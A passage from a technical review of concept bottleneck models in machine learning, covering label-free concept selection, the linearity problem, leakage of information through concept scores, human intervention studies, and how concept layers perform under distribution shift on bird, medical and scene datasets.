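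A *label-free CBM* also automates the choice of concepts. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) describes the procedure. Engineers first prompt the language model GPT-3 with requests such as "List the most important features for recognizing" a given class. They filter the answers, for example by removing near-duplicates. They then use CLIP, which converts images and phrases into vectors that are similar when the image and phrase match. The similarity between a photograph and the phrase "striped chest" serves as a concept score. Finally, they train a concept layer on top of an existing network so that each unit's activations follow CLIP's scores for one phrase, and fit a label predictor to that layer.

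LaBo, a related system, uses CLIP's own scores and learns only the weights between concepts and classes. According to *Language in a Bottle* (2022), generating the concepts cost about $0.20 per class, or roughly $200 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

Building the network without concept labels gives less control over what the concepts are and whether their scores are right. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) warns that GPT-3 may leave out important concepts and that the method may do poorly where CLIP does. For medical datasets with concept labels, it recommends methods that use those labels.

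Bird attributes may be another weak spot. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly a few concepts stand out for each image in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*. They took the 100 highest concept scores from SAIL, a vision-language model like CLIP, converted them to probabilities and computed the entropy. The entropy is highest, at ln 100 ≈ 4.61, when all 100 are equal, and lower when a few concepts dominate. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, concepts written by GPT-3 averaged 3.66, compared with 4.50 for vocabulary from an article on Roman law. On CUB, the human-chosen bird attributes averaged 4.31, not far below the 4.49 for the Roman law vocabulary.

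### The linearity problem

Tapli and colleagues found that CBMs of a common design reached over 85% accuracy on the 100-class ImageNet using Roman law terms as concepts, which should be useless for classifying photographs. The CBMs also passed 85% with random strings of letters such as "yeoxs".

The reason is simple algebra. Let a be the vector of features that the original network computes from an image. In a label-free CBM, the concept layer multiplies it by a matrix W_c and the label predictor multiplies the result by another matrix W_f:

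label scores = W_f (W_c a) = (W_f W_c) a = W a

Two linear steps in a row are equivalent to one. If the concept layer has enough independent directions, training can find a W_f that produces almost any W, including the one an ordinary linear classifier would have learned from a. Tapli and colleagues call this the *linearity problem*. The calculation still goes through the concept layer, but the names of the units make almost no difference to the answer, so a list of the "most important concepts" explains very little.

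Results for LaBo similarly suggest that better concepts help only when there are few images to learn from. With one training image per class, LaBo reached 51.1% accuracy on ImageNet using concepts from the largest GPT-3 model and 43.1% using concepts from a much smaller one. With the full training set, the figures were 83.97% and 83.96%.

To fix this, Tapli and colleagues add a non-linear step, a ReLU, inside the concept predictor, so that the two matrices no longer reduce to a single matrix. Accuracy with the random strings then fell by about 25 points on the 100-class ImageNet, to around 60%. Guessing would give 1%, so the meaningless concepts must still be passing on a great deal of information about the class, which researchers call *leakage*.

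### The accuracy gap and missing concepts

Researchers usually compare these models with a *linear probe*, a linear classifier fitted directly to the same features without any concepts. On the 100-class version of ImageNet, Tapli and colleagues' non-linear CBM reached 82.3% accuracy, compared with 91.3% for the probe. Training the CBM to imitate the probe's outputs raised its accuracy to 85.5%. On Places365, a collection of scenes, the same method reached 35.4%, compared with 47.3% for the probe. With a stronger image network and a different vision-language model, the CBM scored 96.1%, close to the probe's 96.6%.

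Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared nine concept-based models with a probe on 11 datasets. Four of the datasets show the range:

| Dataset | Linear probe | LaBo | Label-free CBM | PS-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | 67.4% | 66.8% | 58.6% | 70.1% |
| ImageNet | 72.6% | 72.1% | 67.5% | 74.0% |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 79.8% | 77.1% | 70.2% | 83.4% |
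| Satellite images (Resisc45) | 85.4% | 84.1% | 84.5% | 87.5% |

The label-free CBM trailed the probe on all 11 datasets. Its largest gap, 9.6 points, was on skin lesions, which fits the warning about medical data. PS-CBM, Zhao and colleagues' own model, beat the probe on all 11, so a concept layer doesn't have to lower accuracy. They showed GPT-4o sample images when asking it for concepts, and merged concepts that responded to the same pictures. Part of PS-CBM's advantage may come from another CLIP model, which helped produce the concept labels but wasn't used for the probe.

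Accuracy drops when the concepts omit something the label depends on. A strict CBM assumes that once the concepts are known, the input adds no information about the label (y ⊥ x | c). If two species have the same values for all 112 concepts, f can't distinguish them, however clear the photograph is.

To estimate how much CUB's concepts reveal about a bird's species, Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on only the crowdworkers' annotations of each photograph. The best identified 37.5% of the birds correctly, while CBMs commonly report over 70%. A CBM could exceed 37.5% by using the concepts alone, because the annotations contain errors and yes-or-no labels omit detail, such as how curved a beak is. Even so, a large share of CBMs' usual accuracy may come from something other than the annotated concepts.

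Each added concept also gives the model another chance to make a mistake. Skirzyński and colleagues illustrate this with Sudoku, where a finished board is valid only if all 27 rows, columns and blocks are valid. If a model has an independent 1% chance of misjudging each one, it rejects a valid board with probability 1 − 0.99²⁷, or about 24%.

### Letting extra information through

Some designs make up for missing concepts by giving the label predictor extra information. The simplest, a hybrid CBM, adds units to the concept layer that have no assigned meaning. *Interpretable Prognostics with Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) notes that these units improve performance when the concept set is incomplete but make the layer harder to interpret.

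A *residual connection* passes the original network's features a directly to the output:

label scores = W₁ĉ + W₂a

According to *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), the hybrid version of the post-hoc CBM, PCBM-h, adds the output of a second predictor that takes the original features as input to the concept-based prediction. Another design, the incremental residual CBM, is meant to match the extra directions to further concepts that people can name.

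A residual connection weakens interventions. In the sparrow example, suppose W₂a added 3 points to Le Conte's because g's mistake about the chest also affected the residual path. After the user's correction, Savannah would have 3.8 points and Le Conte's 4.6, so the answer would still be wrong. The remaining error comes from the evidence in a, which the user can't see or correct.

*Concept embedding models* give each concept a vector instead of a single number. Espinosa Zarlenga and Barbiero (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, compute two vectors from the image for each concept, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent", and mix them according to the concept's predicted probability p:

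v = p v⁺ + (1 − p) v⁻

The label predictor receives the mixed vectors, and an intervention sets p to 1 or 0. Because v⁺ depends on the image, the vector for "striped chest" can also encode how wide the stripes are, or anything else that helps identify the species. Espinosa Zarlenga and Barbiero report accuracy that matches or beats that of networks without concepts, and larger gains from interventions than with standard CBMs.

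Users see only the concept probabilities, however. When Saralajew and colleagues trained a concept embedding model on CUB, it identified the species correctly 76.9% of the time. A linear classifier given only the probabilities reached 69.7%. When they trained on the annotations of individual photographs, the figures were 67.5% and 52.2%. So between 7 and 15 points of accuracy appear to depend on information that is in the vectors but not in the probabilities. For an ordinary joint CBM, the differences were 3.6 and 1.0 points.

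### Concept bottlenecks for language models

A text classifier that predicts whether a restaurant review is positive might use concepts such as "overpriced" or "amazing flavours". One early design, the text bottleneck model, uses GPT-4 to judge which concepts apply to each text and fits a linear predictor to GPT-4's answers. Running GPT-4 on every text becomes expensive for large datasets. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) builds a concept layer into the language model and labels the concepts in the training texts without GPT-4, which makes the method practical for datasets of more than 500,000 texts.

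The same paper extends the method to models that generate text. A short list of concepts can't hold everything a model needs to choose its next word, so this version also has units without assigned meanings. Information about a concept can also travel through these units, which is much the same weakness that a residual connection has.

A bottleneck can also sit outside the language model. Skirzyński and colleagues describe *typed decision models*, in which a language model answers fixed questions and a rule written by a developer turns the answers into a decision, such as whether a software agent may take its next action. The questions serve as the concepts. The developer can read and change the rule but can't see how the language model arrived at each answer.

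### Do concepts help people make decisions?

Most of the evidence on interventions comes from simulated experts. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested 705 real people on two tasks. One group judged whether emails were fraudulent, and the other told Savannah sparrows from Le Conte's sparrows. Each person classified ten items, and the model was right about eight of them. Participants got one of four levels of help, and their average accuracy was:

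| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and six concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

The three kinds of help did not differ significantly from one another in either task. In the sparrow task, only the two groups who saw concepts did significantly better than people with no help, but this doesn't show that concepts are better than the answer alone.

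Bogani and colleagues' claim that CBMs can beat ordinary AI support rests mainly on a comparison that excludes some participants. About a third of the people who could change the sparrow concepts never did. Without them, the group's accuracy was 86%, compared with 79% for people who saw only the answer, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The people who changed concepts may have been more careful to begin with. The researchers reply that the same exclusion made no difference for emails, so self-selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

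Participants were more likely to change the model's wrong concept values than its correct ones. For sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong values and 5% of the correct ones. For emails, where concepts such as "time pressure" are a matter of judgement, the figures were 22% and 9%, and interventions didn't improve accuracy. Seeing the concepts may still have helped people resist the model's mistakes. When it misclassified an email, people who saw its concepts but couldn't change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer.

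The sparrow task was also easier to check than most real ones. It had only two species and six concepts. The researchers verified the labels by hand and chose photographs in which every concept was visible. A user of the full CUB model would face 200 species and 112 concepts, some of them not visible in the photograph.

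## When has a concept layer improved accuracy under shift?

Concept layers have improved accuracy under several kinds of shift, usually when the shift changes something the concepts leave out. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from the layer itself, because concept-based models often receive information that the networks they are compared with do not.

### Birds on unfamiliar backgrounds

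Koh and colleagues ran an early test with a dataset called TravelingBirds, which they made by cutting the CUB birds out of their photographs and pasting them onto new scenes. They gave each of the 200 species its own randomly chosen kind of place in training, then reassigned the places for the test. For example, every black-billed cuckoo might appear on a forest path in training and in a coffee shop in the test. This shift is harsher than the one in Waterbirds, where the background still indicates the correct class for half the test images.

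| Model | Wrong species, ordinary CUB | Wrong species, TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, no concepts | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Independent | 24.0% | 48.2% |

The bottleneck models' error rates were 13 to 15 percentage points lower than the end-to-end network's. But the bottleneck models still misidentified almost half the birds, at least double their error rate on ordinary photographs. Their concept predictions also got worse, with about eight of the 112 concepts wrong per photograph instead of about four.

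Koh and colleagues attribute the advantage to several species sharing each concept, so that it appears against several backgrounds in the training images. Each concept applies to at least ten species, so a network would have to learn ten or more kinds of background to predict "black wings" from the background alone, while an end-to-end network needs to learn only one kind to predict a species.

Such a list would still work perfectly in training, because the place determines the species and, as Saralajew and colleagues point out, the species determines every concept label. The labels make the shortcut harder to learn but don't rule it out, which may explain many of the remaining errors.

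Koh and colleagues also reported no TravelingBirds result for an important baseline, a *multitask* network that learns to predict the concepts as a side task but doesn't have to use them to predict the species. This network had the lowest error of all on ordinary CUB, 16.2%. Training on concept labels, even with no bottleneck, might have produced some or all of the robustness on TravelingBirds. Koh and colleagues call the test a toy experiment and say they wouldn't expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

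### Medical concepts from documents

In *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) included the kind of baseline that TravelingBirds lacks. They built ten two-class datasets, five of chest X-rays and five of skin lesions, each with a planted shortcut. In one, the training images of one class came from a hospital in Barcelona and those of the other from a hospital in Vienna, and the test set swapped the hospitals. A model that recognises only the hospital would score close to 100% on familiar data and close to 0% on the test set, compared with 50% on both for guessing.

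Their model, KnoBo, is a CBM built in three steps:

- GPT-4 reads passages retrieved from medical documents and writes 150 yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?"
- A language model answers each question for a separate collection of images, using the radiologists' reports. The researchers train one small classifier per question on these answers. Skin images had no reports, so GPT-4V wrote captions for them.
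- A linear layer predicts the diagnosis from the classifiers' outputs. A language model states in advance whether each concept should count for or against each diagnosis, and training penalises weights that disagree.

For N classes and K concepts, the penalty in the last step is

(1/NK) Σ |tanh(w) − w_prior|

where w is a learned weight and w_prior is +1 or −1. The tanh function squeezes each weight into the range from −1 to 1 so that the two are comparable.

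The table gives accuracy on the reversed test sets, averaged over five datasets for each type of image. It also gives accuracy on ten datasets with no planted shortcut.

| Model | X-rays, link reversed | X-rays, ordinary | Skin, link reversed | Skin, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned vision transformer | 17.0% | 70.2% | 47.6% | 84.3% |
| Linear probe | 30.7% | 73.8% | 52.1% | 82.8% |
| Same concept data, no bottleneck (LSL) | 55.1% | 67.0% | 59.1% | 77.2% |
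| Same concepts plus a residual (PCBM-h) | 30.6% | 74.7% | 52.0% | 81.7% |
| KnoBo | 58.8% | 73.1% | 70.5% | 78.1% |

KnoBo beat the fine-tuned transformer by 41.8 points on the reversed X-rays and 22.9 on the reversed skin images. On the X-rays, however, it was only about nine points better than guessing, and on ordinary skin images it scored about six points below the transformer.

The LSL (*language-shaped learning*) row helps to separate the effect of the concept data from that of the bottleneck. For LSL, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer on the data they had used to train KnoBo's concept classifiers, then fitted an ordinary linear layer to its features. On the reversed X-rays, LSL achieved 38 of the 42 points that KnoBo gained over the standard transformer. On skin images, it achieved about half of KnoBo's gain. LSL did noticeably worse than KnoBo on ordinary X-rays, so the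 bottleneck's clearest benefit for X-rays was robustness with a smaller loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

PCBM-h used KnoBo's concept list but could also use the original features through a residual connection, and it did no better than a plain linear probe. This suggests that the label predictor will use the shortcut if any of its inputs still contain it. The residual connection may not be the only cause, because PCBM-h also measured its concepts by CLIP similarity instead of with trained classifiers. When Yang and colleagues used CLIP similarity in KnoBo, its overall score, which averages the planted-shortcut and ordinary datasets, fell from 73.7% to 69.9% on X-rays and from 78.2% to 73.4% on skin images.

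The documents added little accuracy, presumably because GPT-4 could already supply most of the relevant medical knowledge. The main results use concepts from PubMed research articles. Averaged over familiar and reversed data, these scored 74.3% on X-rays, compared with 72.9% for concepts that GPT-4 generated without documents and 72.0% for concepts from textbooks. On skin images, PubMed concepts and those generated without documents both scored about 78%. The documents do let a doctor trace each concept to its source.

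### Deleting a misleading concept

If a concept-based model has learned a shortcut, its users may be able to find it in the list of concepts and delete it. Bénard, Arfib and colleagues tested this in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026), using MetaShift, a collection of photographs grouped by the objects that appear together. The models had to recognise aeroplanes, beds, cars, cows and keyboards. In one version, most beds in the training images appeared with cats, and the beds in the test images appeared with dogs.

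They compared the usual linear label predictor with their own, which learns a curve for each concept and adds up the results:

class score = b + Σⱼ fⱼ(cⱼ)

A curve can stay flat until a concept's score passes some threshold and then rise steeply. The method fits small decision trees to the concept scores, then uses the Hoeffding decomposition to work out each concept's separate contribution. It is designed to drop a concept that only duplicates information in others. Both models could use about ten concepts per class.

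The researchers then set the contribution of "cat" to zero without retraining. The linear model's accuracy on beds fell from 78% to 0%, while the Hoeffding model's fell from 87% to 82%. They repeated the test on five other shifts, and the average accuracy over all classes was:

| Model | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.850 | 0.781 |
| Hoeffding | 0.848 | 0.831 |

The Hoeffding model finished 0.050 ahead only because deleting concepts reduced its accuracy less. Deletion lowered its accuracy in four of the six shifts and raised it in one, by 0.004. The experiment shows that this model tolerates deletion better, but it doesn't show that deletion makes a model more robust.

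Bénard and colleagues conclude that the linear model had relied entirely on the cat shortcut, but before the deletion it recognised 78% of the beds that appeared with dogs, so it can't have needed a cat in the picture. A more likely explanation is that the "cat" score is above zero for almost any photograph, since it measures the similarity between an image and a phrase. Deleting it would then lower the "bed" score on every image, enough that some other class always scored higher. The researchers explain their Waterbirds results similarly, saying that deletion without retraining left the classifiers badly calibrated.

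Retraining with only the concepts that describe birds did help on a version of Waterbirds whose training set had no birds on mismatched backgrounds. Accuracy on waterbirds over land rose from 34.9% to 41.3% for the Hoeffding model and from 22.1% to 35.2% for the linear one. Both figures are still low. In the background-swapping study mentioned earlier, an ordinary network trained without mismatched images had a worst-group accuracy of 33.4%, but the comparison is rough because the underlying networks differ.

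### Removing concepts and retraining

Deletion can fail in a second way, because the remaining concepts may carry the same information as the deleted ones. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) describe a Waterbirds model that relied on "beach", "lake" and "forest". After they removed the background concepts and retrained the model in the usual way, it picked up "water" and "bamboo" instead, because using the background still helped it fit the training data.

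Their method, CBDebug, changes the training data as well. A person first marks the concepts that the model shouldn't use. The model's scores on those concepts then give an estimate of how strongly each training image shows the unwanted property. If y is an image's label and v is its list of scores on the marked concepts, CBDebug creates a second dataset by shuffling the labels, which breaks any link between y and v. It trains a classifier to estimate the probability η that a pair (y, v) came from the shuffled set, and gives the image the weight

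u = η / (1 − η)

With a perfect classifier, the weight u would equal p(y)p(v) / p(y, v), which is large for combinations that are rarer than they would be if label and background were independent. In the Waterbirds training set, 23% of the birds are waterbirds and 74% of the backgrounds are land, so about 17% of the images would show waterbirds on land if the two were independent. Only 1.2% do, so the ideal weight for each of these images is about 14.7. With one participant's feedback, CBDebug gave them an average weight of 7.1, probably because concept scores measure the background imperfectly.

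CBDebug also edits images that have low weights. For example, it might blend some bamboo into a photograph of a waterbird on water and keep the label "waterbird".

Six computer science graduate students acted as the experts. Each marked concepts in two kinds of model. PIP-Net uses recurring image patches that it discovers itself, and the post-hoc CBM uses named concepts. The second dataset was a different MetaShift task, telling cats from dogs when one appears mostly indoors and the other mostly outdoors. Worst-group accuracy was:

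| Method | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Removal only | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

CBDebug had the best result in every column. Its largest gain, 26 points for the post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds, is also the least certain, with a standard deviation of 16 points across the six sessions. The model's worst-group accuracy was still lower than that of the ordinary ResNet-50 in Sagawa and colleagues' original experiment. With PIP-Net, a method that reweights images without human feedback scored 75.4% on Waterbirds and 56.0% on MetaShift, about four points and one point below CBDebug.

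The feedback doesn't seem to require much expertise. When GPT-3.5 marked the concepts in place of the students, CBDebug reached 58.3% with the post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds. On CelebA, which contains celebrity portraits in which hair colour is linked to gender, worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. The main instruction to GPT-3.5 was to mark anything that wasn't a physical attribute of the object. That rule suits birds and pets better than it would suit many medical problems.

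### Adapting concepts to new data

CBDebug tries to prepare a model before it meets new data, whereas CONDA adjusts the model's concepts once some of the new data have arrived. Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024) proposed CONDA in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models*. It starts with a CBM built on a large pre-trained network and uses only unlabelled images from the new setting, without the original training data. It adjusts the directions that represent the concepts, then the weights of the label predictor, and can add a few new concepts to cover what the old ones miss. Choi and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 28% after deployment, which made the CBM roughly as accurate as classifiers that don't use concepts.

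The adaptation uses the system's own predictions in place of true labels, so it could reinforce an error that affects most of the new images. Enouen and Galhotra also point out that none of the concepts Choi and colleagues used on Waterbirds distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds well. A higher score on that dataset therefore wouldn't show that the model had learned to recognise birds by their features.

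In *A Self-explaining Neural Architecture for Generalizable Concept Learning*, Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024) train a network on many examples from the old domain and a few from the new one. The network learns its own concepts. For each class, it keeps a prototype, the average of the concept values from both domains, and training pulls every example of the class towards it. An object should then have similar concept values in a photograph and in a drawing. They report better accuracy in the new domain than earlier self-explaining networks. Unlike the models in the previous experiments, both this method and CONDA learn from data in the new domain.

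### Concepts as a training signal

Concepts can also guide training without becoming part of the finished model. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, start with ordinary image networks already trained on ImageNet. GPT-4o-mini lists visible features for each class, such as "long beak", and a segmentation model finds them in the training images. Together, the regions it finds form a mask S for each image. The researchers then compute a relevance map Φ, a kind of saliency map with values between 0 and 1, and fine-tune the network to minimise a weighted sum of

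−(average of log Φ inside S) and −(average of log(1 − Φ) outside S)

The first term rewards relevance on the concepts, and the second penalises relevance elsewhere. A third term keeps the network confident in the class it already predicts. The procedure uses only 1,500 images, three from each of 500 classes.

In one comparison, a vision transformer's accuracy rose from 16.1% to 26.1% on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because standard models fail on them, and from 35.1% to 42.3% on ObjectNet. The gains were much smaller on sketches, which have little background to mislead a model. Across four networks, ImageNet-A accuracy improved by 8.0 points on classes absent from the fine-tuning images and 7.3 points on classes present in them, so the networks hadn't just memorised where to look for particular animals.

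To test whether the concepts mattered, Elisha and colleagues repeated the procedure with masks of the whole object:

| Vision transformer | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.5% | 16.1% | 35.1% |
| Whole-object masks | 80.3% | 24.1% | 41.7% |
| Concept masks | 82.6% | 26.1% | 42.3% |

Whole-object masks produced about four-fifths of the concept masks' improvement on ImageNet-A and nine-tenths on ObjectNet. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from training the network to ignore the background, although Elisha and colleagues interpret the remaining difference as evidence that concepts give much stronger guidance. In another test, removing the term that rewards relevance on the concepts left ImageNet-A accuracy unchanged at 24.1%, while removing the term that penalises relevance elsewhere lowered it to 19.1%. The full method's accuracy on ImageNet-A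 varies between 24.1% and 27.8% across the paper's tables, a range wider than the gap between the two kinds of mask. The concepts had a clearer advantage on ordinary ImageNet, where whole-object masks slightly reduced accuracy.

### How many concepts, and how good?

Koh and colleagues' linear analysis, described earlier, assumes that the concepts capture everything the label depends on. Luyten and van der Schaar (2024) dropped that assumption in *A Theoretical Design of Concept Sets*. In their theory, the number of training examples a model needs depends on the size of its concept set and on the set's *misspecification*, the error that remains because the concepts leave something out. A smaller set lets a model learn from fewer examples, but more data can't remove the error from misspecification.

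Ordinary linear regression gives a simple version of this trade-off. Suppose a model has n training examples, d input features and label noise with variance σ². On inputs like those in the training set, its expected error beyond that of the best linear rule is

σ²d/n

If the model uses k accurately measured concepts instead, this becomes

σ²k/n + B

where B is the misspecification error. The concepts give the lower error when

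B < σ²(d − k)/n

With 768 features, 50 concepts and a noise variance of 1, the concepts give lower error at 2,000 training examples if B is below 0.359. At 100,000 examples, B must be below about 0.007. A rough list of concepts can therefore help when training data are scarce but hurt when they are plentiful. Luyten and van der Schaar's experiments on MetaShift and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, fit this pattern. Their concept models beat classifiers that used all the features mainly when there were few training examples or the data had shifted.

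B depends on the data, so a shift changes the calculation. In the earlier example with two cues, a model that receives only the animal's shape has a high B in training but is the better choice once the link between background and label disappears.

### Conditions for success

KnoBo's accuracy varied widely with the planted shortcut. When the shortcut was the patient's sex or race, KnoBo scored about 79% on the reversed X-rays. It scored 38.8% when the shortcut was age and 45.3% when it was whether the patient was standing or lying down, both worse than guessing. A list of medical findings can leave out sex and race fairly easily, but age and position may be harder to exclude because they change the findings themselves. For example, the heart often looks larger on an X-ray of someone lying down, so a concept such as "enlarged heart" could reintroduce the shortcut.

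How the concepts are chosen also matters. On the skin images from Barcelona and Vienna, KnoBo scored 77.5% on the reversed test and LaBo scored 8.6%. LaBo had selected its concepts using the training images, in which the hospital predicted the diagnosis, while KnoBo's concepts came from outside that dataset. This test also accounts for most of KnoBo's lead over LSL on skin images. LSL scored 27.9% on it, but trailed KnoBo by an average of only 3.6 points on the other four skin datasets.

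In all these successes, the model received information that the training labels did not contain, such as which medical findings matter, which concepts to ignore or where the object is. An ordinary network trained only on labels lacks that information, so outperforming one doesn't show that a concept layer is the best way to use the information. Yang and colleagues and Elisha and colleagues gave similar information to models whose final structure or masks did not use concepts, and the advantage of concepts shrank to a few points in most tests. Enouen and Galhotra compared CBDebug only with other ways of training concept-based models. CBDebug assigns weights to images, so an ordinary network could also be trained with those weights, but they did not report that experiment.

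## Why do concept layers themselves fail under shift?

A rule about webbed feet holds on any background, but a model can use it only if it recognises webbed feet in the new photographs. A concept predictor is usually an ordinary deep network, so a shift can lower its accuracy just as it can for an end-to-end network. Concept layers also have their own weakness, because their scores can carry information unrelated to the named concepts.

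### How concept errors add up

Suppose a rule needs 12 concepts, and the model gets each one right 97% of the time, independently of the others. It gets all 12 right with probability 0.97¹², or about 69%. If a shift lowers the accuracy on each concept to 85%, that probability falls to 0.85¹², or about 14%.

A weighted sum, which most CBMs use, tolerates some concept errors. Suppose the label predictor has to choose between two species and gives equal weight to every concept on which they differ. It chooses correctly if most of those concepts are right. If the species differ on 12 concepts and each is right 85% of the time, at least seven are right 99.5% of the time. With three concepts, at least two are right 94% of the time, and a single concept is right only 85% of the time, so accuracy drops first for similar species.

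Real errors aren't independent, since one blurred photograph can cause errors in many concepts at once. A strict rule is therefore more reliable than the 14% suggests, because the errors are concentrated in fewer photographs. But a weighted sum is less reliable, because several wrong concepts can outweigh the right ones. Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models got about 93% of concepts right on TravelingBirds, yet they misidentified almost half the birds.

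### Birds with one attribute changed

*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) tests whether concept predictors trained on CUB just recognise the species and recall its attributes. It uses generated pictures of birds with one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. A predictor that relies on the crown should predict yellow, while one that relies on the species should predict blue.

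They used FLUX.1-dev, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until the picture fits a written description. When they asked for a blue jay with a yellow crown, it tended to draw an ordinary blue jay. So they generated two pictures at once from the same noise, one described as a blue jay with a yellow crown and the other as just a bird with a yellow crown.

At each step, the generator estimates how much noise to remove from every part of each picture. At first, the researchers used the average of the two estimates for every part of both pictures. Later, they used the average only where the estimates were similar, and elsewhere each picture kept its own. The first picture could then pick up the yellow crown early and still end up as a blue jay. The researchers discarded the second picture.

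The researchers began with 33 species that the generator drew reliably and 45 candidate attributes, and generated 500 pictures for each suitable pairing of species and attribute. A vision-language model then answered a multiple-choice question about the changed attribute in each picture. For each pairing, the researchers kept the 50 pictures with the most confident correct answers, and they dropped pairings with fewer than 50 correct answers. Volunteers then checked 40 pictures per attribute, and the researchers removed the attributes and pairings that did poorly. The final dataset has 38,400 pictures, covering 32 attributes and 768 pairings.

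Seventeen of those attributes are also among the 112 concepts that CBMs usually learn on CUB. The table shows how often each model predicted the new attribute and how often it still predicted the old one. The last column gives each model's accuracy for SUB's attributes on ordinary CUB photographs.

| Model | Reported the new attribute | Still reported the old one | Accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
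| CBM, independent | 40.8% | 48.4% | 95.9% |
| CBM, joint | 34.3% | 46.0% | 96.1% |
| CBM, independent, trained on labels for each photograph | 32.8% | 26.4% | 81.6% |
| CBM, separate network for each concept | 0.4% | 0.0% | 78.3% |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7% | 12.8% | 77.9% |
| People | 94.0% | 3.2% | 79.4% |

Bader and colleagues stress that every model detected the new attribute less often than the 50% expected from random guessing. That comparison is a little harsh, because a model that rarely reports any attribute will score below 50% on attributes that are present. The model with separate networks almost always answered "absent", which explains both its 0.4% detection rate for the new attribute and its perfect score on the old ones.

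Comparing the two middle columns is more informative. The first two CBMs predicted the removed attribute more often than the one that replaced it, as we would expect if they relied on the species. The concept embedding model predicted the new attribute much more often than the old one, so it responded to the change, but it still missed more than half of the new attributes.

The same problem affects the vision-language models that supply concept scores for label-free CBMs. Bader and colleagues had six of them choose either one attribute from each group, such as the crown colours, or "none". The best, EVA-CLIP, chose the new attribute 46.8% of the time, compared with 9.3% for random guessing and 92.4% for people. The models still chose the old attribute in 18% to 27% of cases.

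SUB's pictures differ from CUB's in more than the changed attribute. They are synthetic, so the generator's style might cause part of the drop. Results on generated birds with no changed attribute would help measure that part. The generator also altered some birds more than intended. For six of the 33 species, volunteers recognised the original species in at most half of the pictures they checked. However, people could almost always identify the changed attribute.

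### Looking at the wrong part of the image

Earlier studies had suggested that concept predictors use the wrong evidence. Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) applied saliency methods to the concept predictions of CBMs and found that the highlighted pixels did not correspond to anything meaningful about the concept. Saliency maps can mislead, so this evidence is weak by itself. Raman and colleagues (2023) found that in many models, a concept's score changed when they altered parts of the input irrelevant to that concept. SUB instead changes the relevant part, and the score often stays the same.

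Correlated concepts are one likely cause. A blue jay's crown and back are both blue, so in training a network can often predict "blue crown" from the back, which is larger and easier to see. Heidemann and colleagues (2023) found that CBMs had more trouble recognising attributes when the concepts were highly correlated.

Noisy labels make the problem worse. Bader and colleagues found that when the majority-vote label for a species marked one of the 17 attributes above as present, the annotations of individual photographs agreed only 57.5% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues found much higher agreement, 82%, over all attributes, probably because most attributes are absent from most birds and annotators usually agree about absent ones.

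Majority voting can label a crow "black wings" even in a photograph where its wings are hidden. A network can't match this label by looking at the wings, but it can by recognising a crow, so training on such labels rewards the wrong method. Labels for individual photographs avoid this problem but contain more annotation mistakes. CBMs trained on these individual labels still missed about two-thirds of the new attributes in SUB, so majority voting can't be the only cause of the failure.

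### How a concept score leaks

A concept predictor can also get a concept right and still pass on information that the concept doesn't contain. American crows and fish crows both have black wings, so "black wings" can't help tell them apart. But suppose the concept predictor tends to give American crows a score of 0.91 and fish crows a score of 0.97. Both scores mean "present", but a label predictor can use the difference by computing

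d = 100 × (score − 0.94)

and giving fish crow the probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)). For a score of 0.97, d is 3 and the probability of fish crow is 95%. For 0.91, d is −3 and the probability is 5%. The model separates the species well, and an explanation of its answer would cite "black wings", which the two species share.

This is an example of leakage, which joint training makes more likely. It can also occur when we train the concept predictor separately, because a network's confidence varies with the bird's appearance. Mahinpei and colleagues described the problem in 2021 and linked it to concept scores that can take any value between 0 and 1.

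Leakage makes the model fragile under shift. If haze lowers every score by 0.05, a fish crow's score falls to 0.92, so d becomes −2 and the model predicts "American crow" with 88% confidence. That score still correctly marks the concept as present, so a test of concept accuracy would not detect the error.

Corrections can also do harm. If a user sees that an American crow has black wings and raises the black-wings score from 0.91 to 1, d becomes 6 and the model predicts "fish crow" with 99.8% confidence.

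Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would remove the difference in this example, but the model could then tell the crows apart only if another concept distinguished them. Rounding also doesn't stop all leakage. If a concept predictor consistently but wrongly predicts "hooked beak" for fish crows, the rounded value still identifies the species.

### Leakage poisoning

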